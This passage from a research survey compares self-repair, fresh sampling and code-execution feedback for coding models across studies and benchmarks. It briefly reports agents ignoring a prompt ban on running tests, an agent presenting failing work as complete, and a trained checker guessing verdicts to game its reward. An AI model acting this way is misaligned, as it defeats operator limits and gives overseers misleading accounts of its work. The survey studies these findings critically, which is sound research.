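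| Setting | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question, one-shot | 33.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 |
| Short question, model criticises itself | 3.4 | 27.4 | 48.3 |
| Short question, user writes a sentence | 27.1 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Short question, user writes a paragraph | 38.1 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Short question, user suggests code changes | 42.8 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Short question, user rewrites the question | 28.9 | 18.3 | 69.3 |

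The model could not recover the missing details by criticizing its own work, so the difference between the second row and those below it mostly reflects what the simulated user knew. On APPS and ClassEval, scores were higher with suggested code changes than with the full question. The simulated user had seen a correct solution, so its suggestions could help with the method as well as the missing details.

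Some models rose or fell four places in the ranking of ten on LiveCodeBench between the one-shot and interactive settings. This set had only 70 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the ranked models, wrote the reference solutions, and Pan and colleagues dropped any question it failed to solve in two attempts, which favours that model. The researchers warn that their simulated user does not stand in for real users.

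*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) kept the full questions and varied the feedback. It tested nine combinations, each with compiler messages, no tests, some tests or all tests, and no comments, novice comments or expert comments. GPT-4o wrote both the novice and the expert comments, and for the expert comments it compared the model's program with the reference solution.

Given compiler messages and expert comments but no test results, GPT-4 rose from 46.0% on its first attempt to 92.5% after ten rounds of feedback. CodeLlama-7B, a much weaker model, rose from 21.8% to 55.2%, higher than GPT-4's first score. Han and colleagues checked that the expert did not reveal the reference code, but a comment can describe the right solution without quoting code. The gains therefore show how well a model follows good advice, but give little evidence of whether it could have found the fault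 alone.

They also built a cheaper version of the benchmark from saved conversations, in which every model revises programs written by CodeLlama-7B instead of its own. Model rankings in the two versions agreed closely, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. Rankings from this kind of benchmark therefore seem to depend little on whether models repair their own code.

### Feedback from counterexamples

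A counterexample is an input on which a program gives the wrong result. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, tested this feedback in a system called A-CEGIS. The model must turn an English description into a regular expression, a pattern that accepts some strings of text and rejects others. For each of 30 tasks, software generates 12 strings that the reference expression accepts and 12 that it rejects. After a failed attempt, the model sees up to two strings that its expression wrongly rejected and up to two that it wrongly accepted.

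Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 5 of the 30 tasks in one attempt. With up to four turns, it solved 8 when told to correct itself, 7 when told only how many strings it had got wrong, and 27 when shown counterexamples. It made no more attempts on average with counterexamples, so extra tries don't explain the difference. The error count, which helped little here, is similar to the running reward in InterCode's Try Again.

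Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy call the 24 strings a hidden set, but the counterexamples come from the same set that determines the score. In a longer run with up to seven turns, the model solved all 30 tasks by this measure. The researchers then searched for more strings on which the model's expression and the reference disagreed, and allowed up to two more repairs. After those repairs, 23 of the 30 expressions (77%) had no known errors; fewer had been right before them. The search added 80 counterexamples, at most eight per task, so at least ten expressions had passed all 24 strings and were still wrong.

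Some of the benefit probably came from learning what the reference expression meant. One description asks for a string that "contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral". The model's first successful expression accepted any string with "dog" in it. After further counterexamples, the model wrote an expression that fit the description less well, accepting "dog" but rejecting "hotdog". The feedback supplied part of the task, as it did with the shortened questions of Pan and colleagues.

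In *Beyond the Verdict*, by contrast, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) take the feedback from a separate model, Arbiter, rather than from the scoring tests. They trained Arbiter to check solutions to programming contest problems. Arbiter receives the problem and the program, and can run code and write tests, but has no access to the official tests or a reference solution. It returns a verdict, a description of the suspected fault and a short program that generates a counterexample.

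When the researchers rewarded Arbiter only for correct verdicts, it stopped testing and mostly guessed, because 85% of the training programs were wrong. So they gave most of the reward for finding an input that broke the program. After training, Arbiter found such an input for 62.67% of wrong programs, up from 40.61%.

Deng and colleagues then used Arbiter to help GPT-OSS-120B solve the problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model's expected score was 334.6 points with feedback from the official judge, which gives a result but no explanation. With Arbiter's feedback, it was 385.46, above the gold medal threshold. Both set-ups allowed up to 50 official submissions per problem. Because Arbiter had no answers to leak, this is better evidence for the value of a diagnosis than a score from A-CEGIS or a simulated expert. But Arbiter also required its own training and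 computing time, and the comparison doesn't show what GPT-OSS-120B would have scored if it had used the same computing time for further attempts.

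## Whether repair beats drawing a new solution

A second attempt can succeed by luck alone, so researchers who claim that a model debugs its own code need to compare repair with fresh sampling on the same budget. In fresh sampling, the model tries again without seeing its failed program. Small models at best do as well with repair as with fresh sampling, and often do worse. The most capable models tested this way did better with repair, but only when the harness gave them the pass/fail result of their last attempt.

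### What a second draw is worth

Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks on its first attempt and repairs 25% of its failed programs when it sees their error messages. Its score after two attempts is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%. The gain of 17.5 percentage points looks like considerable skill at debugging.

The score from two fresh samples depends on how the model's 30% success rate is spread over the tasks. If every task has a 30% chance of success, two fresh samples solve 1 − 0.7² = 51% of them, which is more than repair solves. If the model instead has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its one-shot score is still 30%, but two fresh samples solve only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4²) = 42%, which is less than repair solves. Ten samples would solve 97% of the tasks in the first case, but no number of samples could solve more than 50% in the second.

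In general, one fresh sample rescues a share of the failed tasks equal to

p × (1 − ρ)

where p is the one-shot success rate and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how far success depends on the task instead of luck. It is the variance of the success chances across tasks divided by p(1 − p). When all tasks have the same chance, ρ is 0 and a fresh sample rescues 30% of failures. In the example with unequal chances, ρ is 0.09/0.21 = 0.43, so a fresh sample rescues 17% of failures, fewer than the 25% that the model can repair.

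A one-shot score gives p but not ρ, which researchers can estimate only from several attempts at each task. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated ρ from 147,002 recorded runs of agents on reported problems in real software projects. For four combinations of model and harness, ρ was between 0.71 and 0.82. If an agent solved 30% of such tasks, a second fresh attempt would solve only 6% to 9% of the tasks it had failed. Repair therefore needs to fix fewer failures to beat a fresh attempt on these tasks, although tasks that fresh attempts rarely solve may also be hard to repair.

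### Programs or tokens

A fair comparison also gives both methods the same budget. The simplest way to measure it is to count programs, so that one repair counts the same as one fresh sample. But a repair usually takes more computing, because the model reads its failed program and the feedback, and often writes an explanation before the new code. Counting the tokens the model writes includes the explanation but not the longer prompt.

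The usual pass@k measure doesn't account for the computation used in repair. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* points out that this puts one-shot methods at a disadvantage, because a single multi-turn sample can contain several programs. The paper recommends pass n@k instead, in which the model writes k programs in total across all turns and submits n of them.

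### The repair tree

The equal-budget comparison for self-repair goes back to Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They described the process as a *repair tree*. The task description is the root, from which the model writes n₁ first programs. The harness runs each of them on the tests. If none passes, each program branches into n₂ repairs, and for each repair the model writes a short explanation of the fault followed by a new program. The tree can contain up to

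k = n₁ + n₁ × n₂

programs, so the researchers compared its pass rate with pass@k for fresh samples from the same model.

They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Code Llama 13B, all at temperature 0.8, on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of contest and interview questions. Generating thousands of separate trees would have taken too much compute, so they generated one very large tree per problem, starting from 50 initial programs. They then drew 1,000 smaller trees from it at random for each combination of n₁ and n₂.

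For a similar total number of programs, repair worked better when it started from more first programs. With 10 first programs and one repair of each, GPT-4's pass rate on APPS was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh samples. With 2 first programs and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh samples. Ten repairs of one program all start from the same mistake. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a wider range of first programs makes it more likely that one of them is close enough to a correct solution to repair.

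Even the best overall gains from repair were modest. With GPT-4, repair raised the pass rate on APPS by at most 8% over fresh sampling, measured as a relative gain rather than in percentage points. Code Llama gained up to 10% on HumanEval, while GPT-3.5 mostly matched or trailed fresh sampling on APPS. Gains tended to be larger on harder problems, where GPT-3.5 improved by as much as 34%, though from a low pass rate.

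A high repair rate alone did not predict whether repair would beat drawing a new solution. GPT-4 repaired 28.8% of its failed programs on introductory APPS problems and 8.7% on interview problems, but a new solution is also more likely to be correct on the introductory problems.

Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the budget measured in generated tokens, including those in the explanations, and saw the same broad pattern. In one version, the model worked on one program at a time and stopped as soon as one passed, much as a person would use a chat assistant. Repair did somewhat worse in this version, especially where fresh samples already succeeded often.

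The researchers suspected that the explanations were limiting repair. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations for Code Llama, the share of successful repairs on HumanEval rose from 9.1% to 39.3%, and repair beat fresh samples from Code Llama at every budget. That comparison favors repair, since anyone with access to GPT-4 could have drawn fresh samples from it instead.

In a final experiment, 15 graduate students and one professional engineer explained the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each explanation. The repairs passed 33.3% of the time when GPT-4 used its own explanations and 52.6% of the time when it used the human ones. A manual check found obvious mistakes in 32 of 80 explanations by GPT-4 and in 7 of 80 by people. GPT-4 could therefore repair many faults that it could not diagnose. The participants could see two of GPT-4's explanations as they wrote,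 and nobody recorded how long they took, so the experiment cannot show whether human help would be worth the time.

### Placebo feedback in small models

A repair prompt combines the failed program, a statement that it is wrong and usually some test results. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effects of these parts with a design borrowed from drug trials, including a placebo. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each wrote one program for each of the 378 tasks in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. Each model then had up to eight retries on every task it had failed.

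In *blind resampling*, the retry prompt was the original task. The placebo prompt added the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect, without details. The feedback prompt also included a failing input, with the expected and actual results. A fourth prompt added an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Retry prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
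|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Original task only (blind resampling) | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and notice (placebo) | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Failed program, test output and diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the 1.5B model, whether repair appeared to help depended on the control. Repair with test output scored 12.2 points higher than no retries but 6.1 points lower than blind resampling. Test output raised scores by 0 to 2.6 points over the placebo, and none of these differences was statistically significant. At 7B, the scores for the four retry prompts were too close to distinguish.

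Blind resampling also used the fewest tokens at every model size. The 1.5B model generated 63,000 tokens with blind resampling, 129,000 with test output and 345,000 with a diagnosis. The feedback came from the same tests used for scoring, which should have favoured the prompts that included test output.

Verma's explanation is *anchoring*, meaning that a model that sees its failed program tends to edit it instead of looking for another approach. With the failed program in the prompt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. The longer prompt is a less likely cause, because adding two solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect in a separate test.

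The penalty for seeing the failed program also appeared in a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder, at 13.8 points for a 1.3B model and 4.5 points for a 6.7B model. Verma reports that the penalty shrinks as the one-shot score rises, with a correlation of 0.96 over six configurations. Much of the shrinkage occurs because a model with a higher one-shot score has fewer failed tasks on which the methods can differ. As a share of the failed tasks, the penalty was 14% to 18% in all four configurations up to 3B, 11% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 7% for Qwen 7B. The penalty does seem smaller for larger models, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

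*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used a similar design with even smaller models, from 0.5B to 1.5B, and kept some tests hidden from every prompt. It covered 290 model-task pairs from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ in which all eight of the model's earlier programs had failed the visible tests. For each pair, the model wrote four more programs with each type of prompt. A task counted as solved if at least one of the four passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

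| Added to the original task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Up to six failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

Every prompt without the failed program led to at least 23 solved tasks, except the one with only the failed tests. Adding the program alone cut the total from 26 to 8, and also adding the results of failed tests brought it back to 26. Generic advice in the same number of bullet points recovered only three tasks, so the test results helped because of their content, not merely because they added text.

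Repair only tied with blind resampling, which is a poor result because the choice of tasks favoured repair. Eight samples had already failed on each task, and these are the tasks where another fresh sample is least likely to work, whereas repair started from the best program so far. Each method solved 26 tasks, 20 of which the other did not solve. A harness that used both might therefore solve more than either alone, although running both in full would need a larger budget.

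Looking back over the results, İşcan found that repair with test results solved 10 more tasks than blind resampling when the best earlier program already passed at least a third of the visible tests, but 8 fewer when it passed none. This fits Olausson and colleagues' idea that repair needs a nearly correct program to work on. But when İşcan ran new trials on the near misses, feedback based on the model's own code did no better than a placebo, so the pattern may have been chance.

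Test results more than doubled the number of solved tasks compared with a placebo in İşcan's study, but had no measurable effect on Verma's 1.5B model. İşcan's prompts contained up to six failed tests, compared with one in Verma's, and covered only tasks that a model had failed repeatedly. The benefit may also be fragile, since in a further sample of 60 failures, two more tasks were solved with İşcan's placebo than with the real test results. Repair with test results did not beat blind resampling in either study.

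### Seven larger models

Arimbur's *How Many Tries Does It Take?* seems to contradict this. All seven models in the study, the smallest with 8B parameters, improved when allowed up to four repairs. The gains ranged from 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and from 16.0 to 30.0 points on 257 MBPP problems. Arimbur concludes that self-repair is now "universally effective".

These gains are measured against the first attempt, though, and Verma's small models also improved by that standard. Some of the improvement had little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, but its first score was low partly because its written reasoning sometimes interfered with the extraction of its code. A new sample could also have avoided that problem.

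Arimbur compared repair with five fresh samples for only four of the models, and only on HumanEval.

| Model | First attempt and up to four repairs | Five fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Fresh sampling solved more problems with the smallest model, repair solved more with two of the larger ones, and the two methods tied with one model. The largest difference was six problems out of 164. Run-to-run variation could explain differences of this size. In a second run with the same repair prompt, Llama 3.3 70B solved 87.8% after two repairs, compared with 90.9% at the same point in the main run. That 3.1-point difference is larger than repair's 2.4-point lead over fresh sampling for this model.

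The two methods also ran at different temperatures, 0 for repair and 0.8 for fresh sampling, as Arimbur acknowledges. A higher temperature gives more varied programs but can make each one less reliable, so it's not clear which method the difference favoured. Running repair at 0.8 as well would have made the comparison cleaner.

Arimbur also found that repair used fewer tokens than fresh sampling, for example 112,000 instead of 231,000 with Llama 3.3 70B. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while fresh sampling apparently always drew all five programs for each problem, or 820 programs at about 280 tokens each. If fresh sampling had also stopped at the first pass, it would probably have needed around 250 programs and 70,000 tokens, fewer than repair. When Verma let both methods stop early, fresh sampling used fewer tokens.

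The repair prompt also made a large difference. Llama 3.3 70B reached 96.3% after two repairs when prompted to reason step by step about the error, 8.5 points more than with the plain prompt. Part of this gain was again variation between runs. A fair comparison would also let the model reason before each fresh sample, because reasoning might help even without an error message.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

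The table sets out the features that could explain the different conclusions.

| Study | Models | Equal-budget control | Tests behind the feedback | Repair compared with fresh sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olausson and colleagues | Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | All models | Same as the scoring tests | From slightly worse to about 10% better |
| İşcan | 0.5B to 1.5B | All models | Visible tests, with hidden tests added for the score | Tied |
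| Verma | 1.3B to 7B | All models | Same as the scoring tests | Clearly worse below 3B, tied at 7B |
| Arimbur | 8B to 70B, Gemini 2.5 | Four of seven, at another temperature | Same as the scoring tests | 3 points worse at 8B, 0 to 4 points better above |

Most of the conflict between studies comes from what they compare repair with. Repair can improve on a model's first attempt and still be no better than drawing a new solution, as with Verma's 1.5B model. In the studies that compare repair with fresh sampling, repair generally does worse in the smallest models and catches up somewhere around 7B to 30B parameters. This pattern is tentative because Arimbur's comparison is noisy and the studies used different tasks.

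The source of the feedback explains less. In Verma's study, repair could gain from fitting programs to the scoring tests, yet it still did worse than blind resampling. In İşcan's study, blind resampling would have led repair by 42 tasks to 35 on the visible tests alone, and the hidden tests removed more of resampling's apparent successes than of repair's. Fitting to the visible tests would have produced the opposite pattern.

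Reusing the tests still raises the absolute scores of both methods, so neither score measures how often a user without those tests would get working code.

### Equal budgets for stronger models

Models that reason at length before they answer might make better use of their mistakes. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 167 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller open models. In the repair condition, the model saw its last program and, in some versions, the errors from the visible tests. For fresh sampling, the researchers chose the program that passed the most tests, counting both the visible tests and extra ones written by Gemini. They used hidden tests for the final score.

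When both methods generated the same number of programs, fresh sampling beat repair for all three models. Part of its advantage came from choosing among several candidates, since a repair chain can break a program that was already correct. But when the researchers chose the best program from each repair chain in the same way, fresh sampling still did better, though by a smaller margin.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the longer prompts were the cause. They put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each problem, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 61% and 63%. However, its successive repairs were more alike than its fresh samples, averaging 0.96 compared with 0.88 on one similarity measure where identical texts score 1. In one case, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, although it kept getting an error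 from the same visible test. This looks much like the anchoring in Verma's small models.

Repair and fresh sampling were allowed the same number of programs, but fresh sampling used more tokens because Gemini wrote much less reasoning when it could see its earlier programs. The result therefore shows that repair was less effective per attempt, but not necessarily per token.

The best equal-budget evidence on frontier models comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents benefit from rewriting their own harness and used fresh sampling and repeated refinement as baselines. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts per task. Each attempt was a whole episode in which the agent could run commands and fix errors. In refinement,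 the agent started each new attempt with a summary of the previous one.

The table shows average success rates over the three models.

| Information about earlier attempts | One attempt | Five fresh attempts | Five refined attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test verdict | 68.2% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Test verdict after each attempt | 67.6% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Without a verdict from the benchmark's tests, fresh sampling did better than refinement for all three models. The model had to choose which of its five fresh attempts to submit, while refinement always submitted its last attempt. With a verdict, any passing attempt counted for both methods, and refinement did better for all three models. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 93.3% with refinement and 87.1% with fresh sampling.

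Even with the verdict, most of the improvement came from extra attempts. Five fresh attempts scored 14.4 points higher than one, and refinement added another 5.1, or about four or five tasks. Wang and colleagues also report a measure they call pass@1, on which fresh sampling scores 82.0% and refinement 76.9%. This comparison is less even because fresh sampling is scored on the best of its five attempts under both measures, while the refinement score changes between them.

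The verdict may have mattered so much because it tells the agent whether its last attempt is worth keeping. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-6-Sol, on software tasks without such a verdict. Each model received only the original request and the files modified by another agent, which had submitted its work as complete although the work still failed some hidden tests. On tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark based on code repositories, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when the same models started from the original files.

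These starting points were often nearly correct, with a median of 98.4% of the hidden tests already passing. Yet in 59% to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. The models usually passed most of those tests when they started from scratch. Li and colleagues call this *acceptance bias*, meaning that the agent judges what remains to be done from the existing work instead of checking that work against the request. The result shows that seeing a flawed solution can hold back even models much stronger than Verma's, but it does not test self-debugging, because another model had written the code and the agent was not told that it had failed.

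An agent that starts again on a large software project has to find the relevant files a second time. Srinivasan and colleagues used their recorded runs to compare continuing a run with abandoning it partway and restarting, under the same total token limit. An agent that gives up after 20,000 of its 75,000 tokens has only 55,000 left for a new attempt. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 settings. The abandoned runs had not yet failed, and many would have succeeded, so this is stronger evidence against restarting early than for repair.

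An agent can also keep its investigation and discard its failed code. *PAUSE* (2026) examined 223 failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported problems from real software projects. The agent received a repair plan from GPT-5.6 Sol and either restarted from the beginning or resumed from just before its first edit, with everything it had read by then in its context. It solved 81 tasks after restarting and 79 after resuming, but restarting took twice as many model calls and 22% more tokens. Resuming from the same point without a plan solved only 9 tasks, so most of the success in both conditions depended on the plan.

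## Repository and terminal tasks, and whether running code helps

On larger benchmarks, an agent works on a whole software project or computer system, where running the tests can take minutes and the hidden tests are unavailable until the end. Running code seems to help less there than one might expect. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that two commercial agents fixed almost as many bugs when they were not allowed to run the project's code. In other studies feedback raised scores, but who wrote the tests affected the size of the gain and sometimes turned it into a loss.

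### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, a real bug report or request from a public software project. The agent gets the issue text and the project's full code repository as it was before the developers resolved the issue. It can search files, edit code and run commands until it submits its solution.

The grader then applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the repository and runs two groups of hidden tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and must pass after the patch. *Pass-to-pass* tests cover features that already worked, so they catch patches that fix the bug but break something else. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

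The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Researchers mostly use two smaller selections, SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks). Human reviewers removed ambiguous tasks from Verified. SWE-bench Pro is newer and harder.

### Terminal-Bench and the final state

A Terminal-Bench task gives the agent an instruction and a command line in a Docker container. The work includes debugging code, configuring systems and recovering from failures, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Each task also has a human-verified solution and a set of tests. The tests check the container's final state, as systems-analysis.ru's *Terminal Bench* explains. If the task is to set up a web server, for example, a test could request a page from it.

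Unlike in InterCode's Bash tasks, an agent can therefore list files or rerun a program to check its work before submitting, and it loses no marks unless the check changes the system.

Terminal-Bench's tasks change between versions. Version 3.0 started with 74 tasks. Version 4.0 removed eight, two of them because every recent model solved them every time, and fixed 19 others. It also set a flat limit of eight hours per task, which the best models rarely reach. A tighter limit can lower the score of an agent that tests its work thoroughly. The first digit of the version number now changes when agents must be rerun, and the second when regrading the saved runs is enough.

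### Scores in 2026

The first three rows of the table give scores that R&D World (2026) collected from the developers' own documents in June 2026. The last row comes from the release of Terminal-Bench 3.0.

| Benchmark | Highest score listed | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5) | 95.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% (Claude Mythos 5) | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% (Claude Mythos 5) | 84.3% |
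| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 34.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 33.8% |

SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best models, since a score of 95.5% leaves only about 22 tasks unsolved. SWE-bench Pro had the same problem within about a year of its 2025 launch, when Scale Labs reported a top score of 23.3%, for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended Pro in February as a replacement for Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after a review found flaws in roughly 30% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

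The harness affects these scores too. On the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. All these agents could run code, so the rankings don't measure how much running it helped.

### How often agents run tests

Lin and colleagues began with 7,745 public records of attempts at SWE-bench Lite and Verified tasks, covering four harnesses and twelve models. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average. GPT-5.2 in the Mini-SWE-agent harness averaged 2.0 runs, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands averaged 18.7. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 15.9 runs in one harness and 10.5 in another, so the harness made a difference even for a single model.

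The tests passed in 57.9% of runs, and more often late in an episode than early. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, for example, the pass rate rose from 42% in the first third of the episode to 72% in the last. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that agents come to understand the problem better. But some of the rise can be explained by agents often starting with a test that reproduces the bug, which should fail until the bug is fixed.

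### Taking test runs away

The records cannot show whether the agents would have failed without running tests, so Lin and colleagues ran an experiment. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Each agent attempted the same 200 tasks, 100 from Lite and 100 from Verified, with five levels of access to execution, which makes 3,000 attempts in all:

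- *Prohibited.* The prompt told the agent not to run tests or the project's scripts. The researchers also left out the other software that the project needs in order to run.
- *Quota of one* and *quota of three.* The prompt set a budget of one or three test runs. A run of a single script cost 0.3 of a test run.
- *Budget-guided.* The agent could run anything, but the prompt asked it to keep the cost in mind.
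- *Unrestricted.* The prompt set no limits.

The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved.

| Agent and task set | Prohibited | Quota of one | Quota of three | Budget-guided | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
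| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The two commercial agents solved an average of 1.25 percentage points more tasks with unrestricted access to code execution than when it was prohibited, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On Lite, Claude Code solved 63% of the tasks without running the project and 64% with it. When it didn't run the project, it used 56% fewer tokens and took about half the time. Codex used 13.5% fewer tokens on Lite and under 1% fewer on Verified. A company that skips test runs also avoids having to build a working environment for every project, which may save more than the reduction in tokens and time.

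The three middle columns are hard to interpret because nothing enforced the quotas. With a quota of one, Claude Code started more than six test runs per task and OpenCode between 11 and 13. On Lite, OpenCode ran tests more often under this quota than with no limit (12.9 times against 10.7) and also read more text. These figures count against Lin and colleagues' conclusion that OpenCode did best with "a single well-chosen execution", and against their suggestion that with unrestricted access the test output crowded its limited context. The clearest difference is that OpenCode produced a patch for 74 of the 100 tasks under the quota and for only 50 without it. It is unclear why the prompt had this effect.

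### How far to trust the small gap

The lack of a significant difference does not rule out a real benefit, because the experiment could easily have missed one of four or five points. The researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks where the two conditions had different outcomes. For Claude Code on Verified there were 15 such tasks, nine solved only with unrestricted access and six only without it. Significance would have required a split of at least 12 to 3, a gap of nine points.

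Lin and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to see whether they could rule out a gap of more than five points in either direction. They could in only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified. Pooling the two commercial agents narrows the range somewhat. In 400 pairs of attempts, the agents succeeded only with unrestricted access in 21 pairs and only when the researchers prohibited test runs in 16. Treating the pairs as independent gives a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of unrestricted access, from a loss of two points to a gain of four. A large benefit on these tasks is unlikely, but a modest one is plausible.

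The ban in the prompt did not stop every test run, though this probably matters little. Claude Code still started about 0.8 test runs per task and got a usable result from roughly half of them, compared with about five usable results per task under unrestricted access. Codex almost never broke the rule. When the researchers blocked the test commands, Claude Code solved 63% of the Verified tasks, one task fewer than with the ban in the prompt.

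Under the ban, the agents could still search and edit the repository over many turns and use a basic Python interpreter for short commands. For example, an agent could run one line to check how Python splits a piece of text. The experiment therefore tests whether running the project helps, which is a narrower question than whether interaction helps. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction and consider the interaction loop itself valuable.

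The agents may also have had less need to run code because the issues and their fixes had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers checked for memorized fixes by comparing each agent's patches from the prohibited and unrestricted attempts. The two patches were identical for 24% of tasks with Claude Code and 1% with Codex, which is evidence against word-for-word recitation. But a model could remember which file to change, and roughly how, and still write the code differently each time.

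OpenCode doesn't settle this point. It was supposed to, because its model's training data ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, but Verified is a selection of older SWE-bench tasks whose fixes were public before that date. OpenCode also solved only 10% of the tasks on average in both conditions and failed 172 of the 200 in both, and a model that rarely comes close to a fix has little opportunity to benefit from feedback, whatever it saw in training.

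The choice of tasks limits the result further. Lin and colleagues took the first 100 tasks of each set in the standard order instead of a random sample, which may favour a few projects if the order groups tasks by project. They also tested whether running code helped more with complex bugs, measuring complexity by the number of separate blocks of code that the developers' fix changed. On Verified, Claude Code solved 64 of the 87 simpler tasks with unrestricted access and 58 without test runs. On the 13 tasks with at least four blocks, it solved three with unrestricted access and six without test runs. The researchers conclude that running code does not help more with complex bugs, but a difference of three tasks is too small to refute the idea.

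### Passing their own tests

One reason running tests adds so little may be that agents can usually find the faulty file by reading. On failed tasks, Claude Code still edited a correct file 85.7% of the time with unrestricted access and 84.5% without test runs, and Codex did so 90.9% and 89.1% of the time. Among tasks solved in both conditions, the commercial agents had edited at least one correct file more than 95% of the time, but this is weaker evidence because a correct fix usually has to change the right file.

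The other reason is that agents' own tests often pass when the patch is wrong. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks on which an agent ran tests after its first edit but its patch failed the official evaluation. Claude Code got at least one passing result on 81% of these tasks, and Codex did on all of them.

The measure is loose because a single pass at any point counts, even if the agent ran an old test unrelated to the bug. The published numbers also don't quite fit together. The analysis covers 84 failed tasks for Claude Code, but the agent failed only 58 in both conditions. The 84 matches the number of tasks it failed in at least one condition, which would include 15 that it solved with unrestricted access. Without those 15, the 81% would still be at least 77%, so the finding would stand.

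OpenCode, by contrast, had trouble writing code that passed any test. It ran tests after editing on only about half of its failed tasks, and it got a pass on 11% of those.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *ExecCritic* how an agent can approve its own mistake. Suppose a function fails on empty lists and the agent overlooks this. It repairs the function for ordinary lists, writes a test with an ordinary list and sees the test pass. More tests from the agent may not help, because the same oversight can affect all of them. On short programs, Chen, Tao and colleagues found that models' own tests more often did harm by rejecting correct code.

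### Five turns on telecoms software

A study of telecoms software found a clearer gain from feedback. For *SWE-Bench 5G*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 210 bugs from three open-source programs for running 5G mobile networks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash solved none of the tasks in single-turn mode, where it received the issue and the source code and wrote one patch. It solved 21 (10%) in multi-turn mode, where the harness applied each patch, compiled the program, ran the tests and returned any error message, for up to five turns.

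These results don't contradict those of Lin and colleagues, whose agents could still explore the project and revise their edits when they could not run it. In single-turn mode, a model can't do any of these things.

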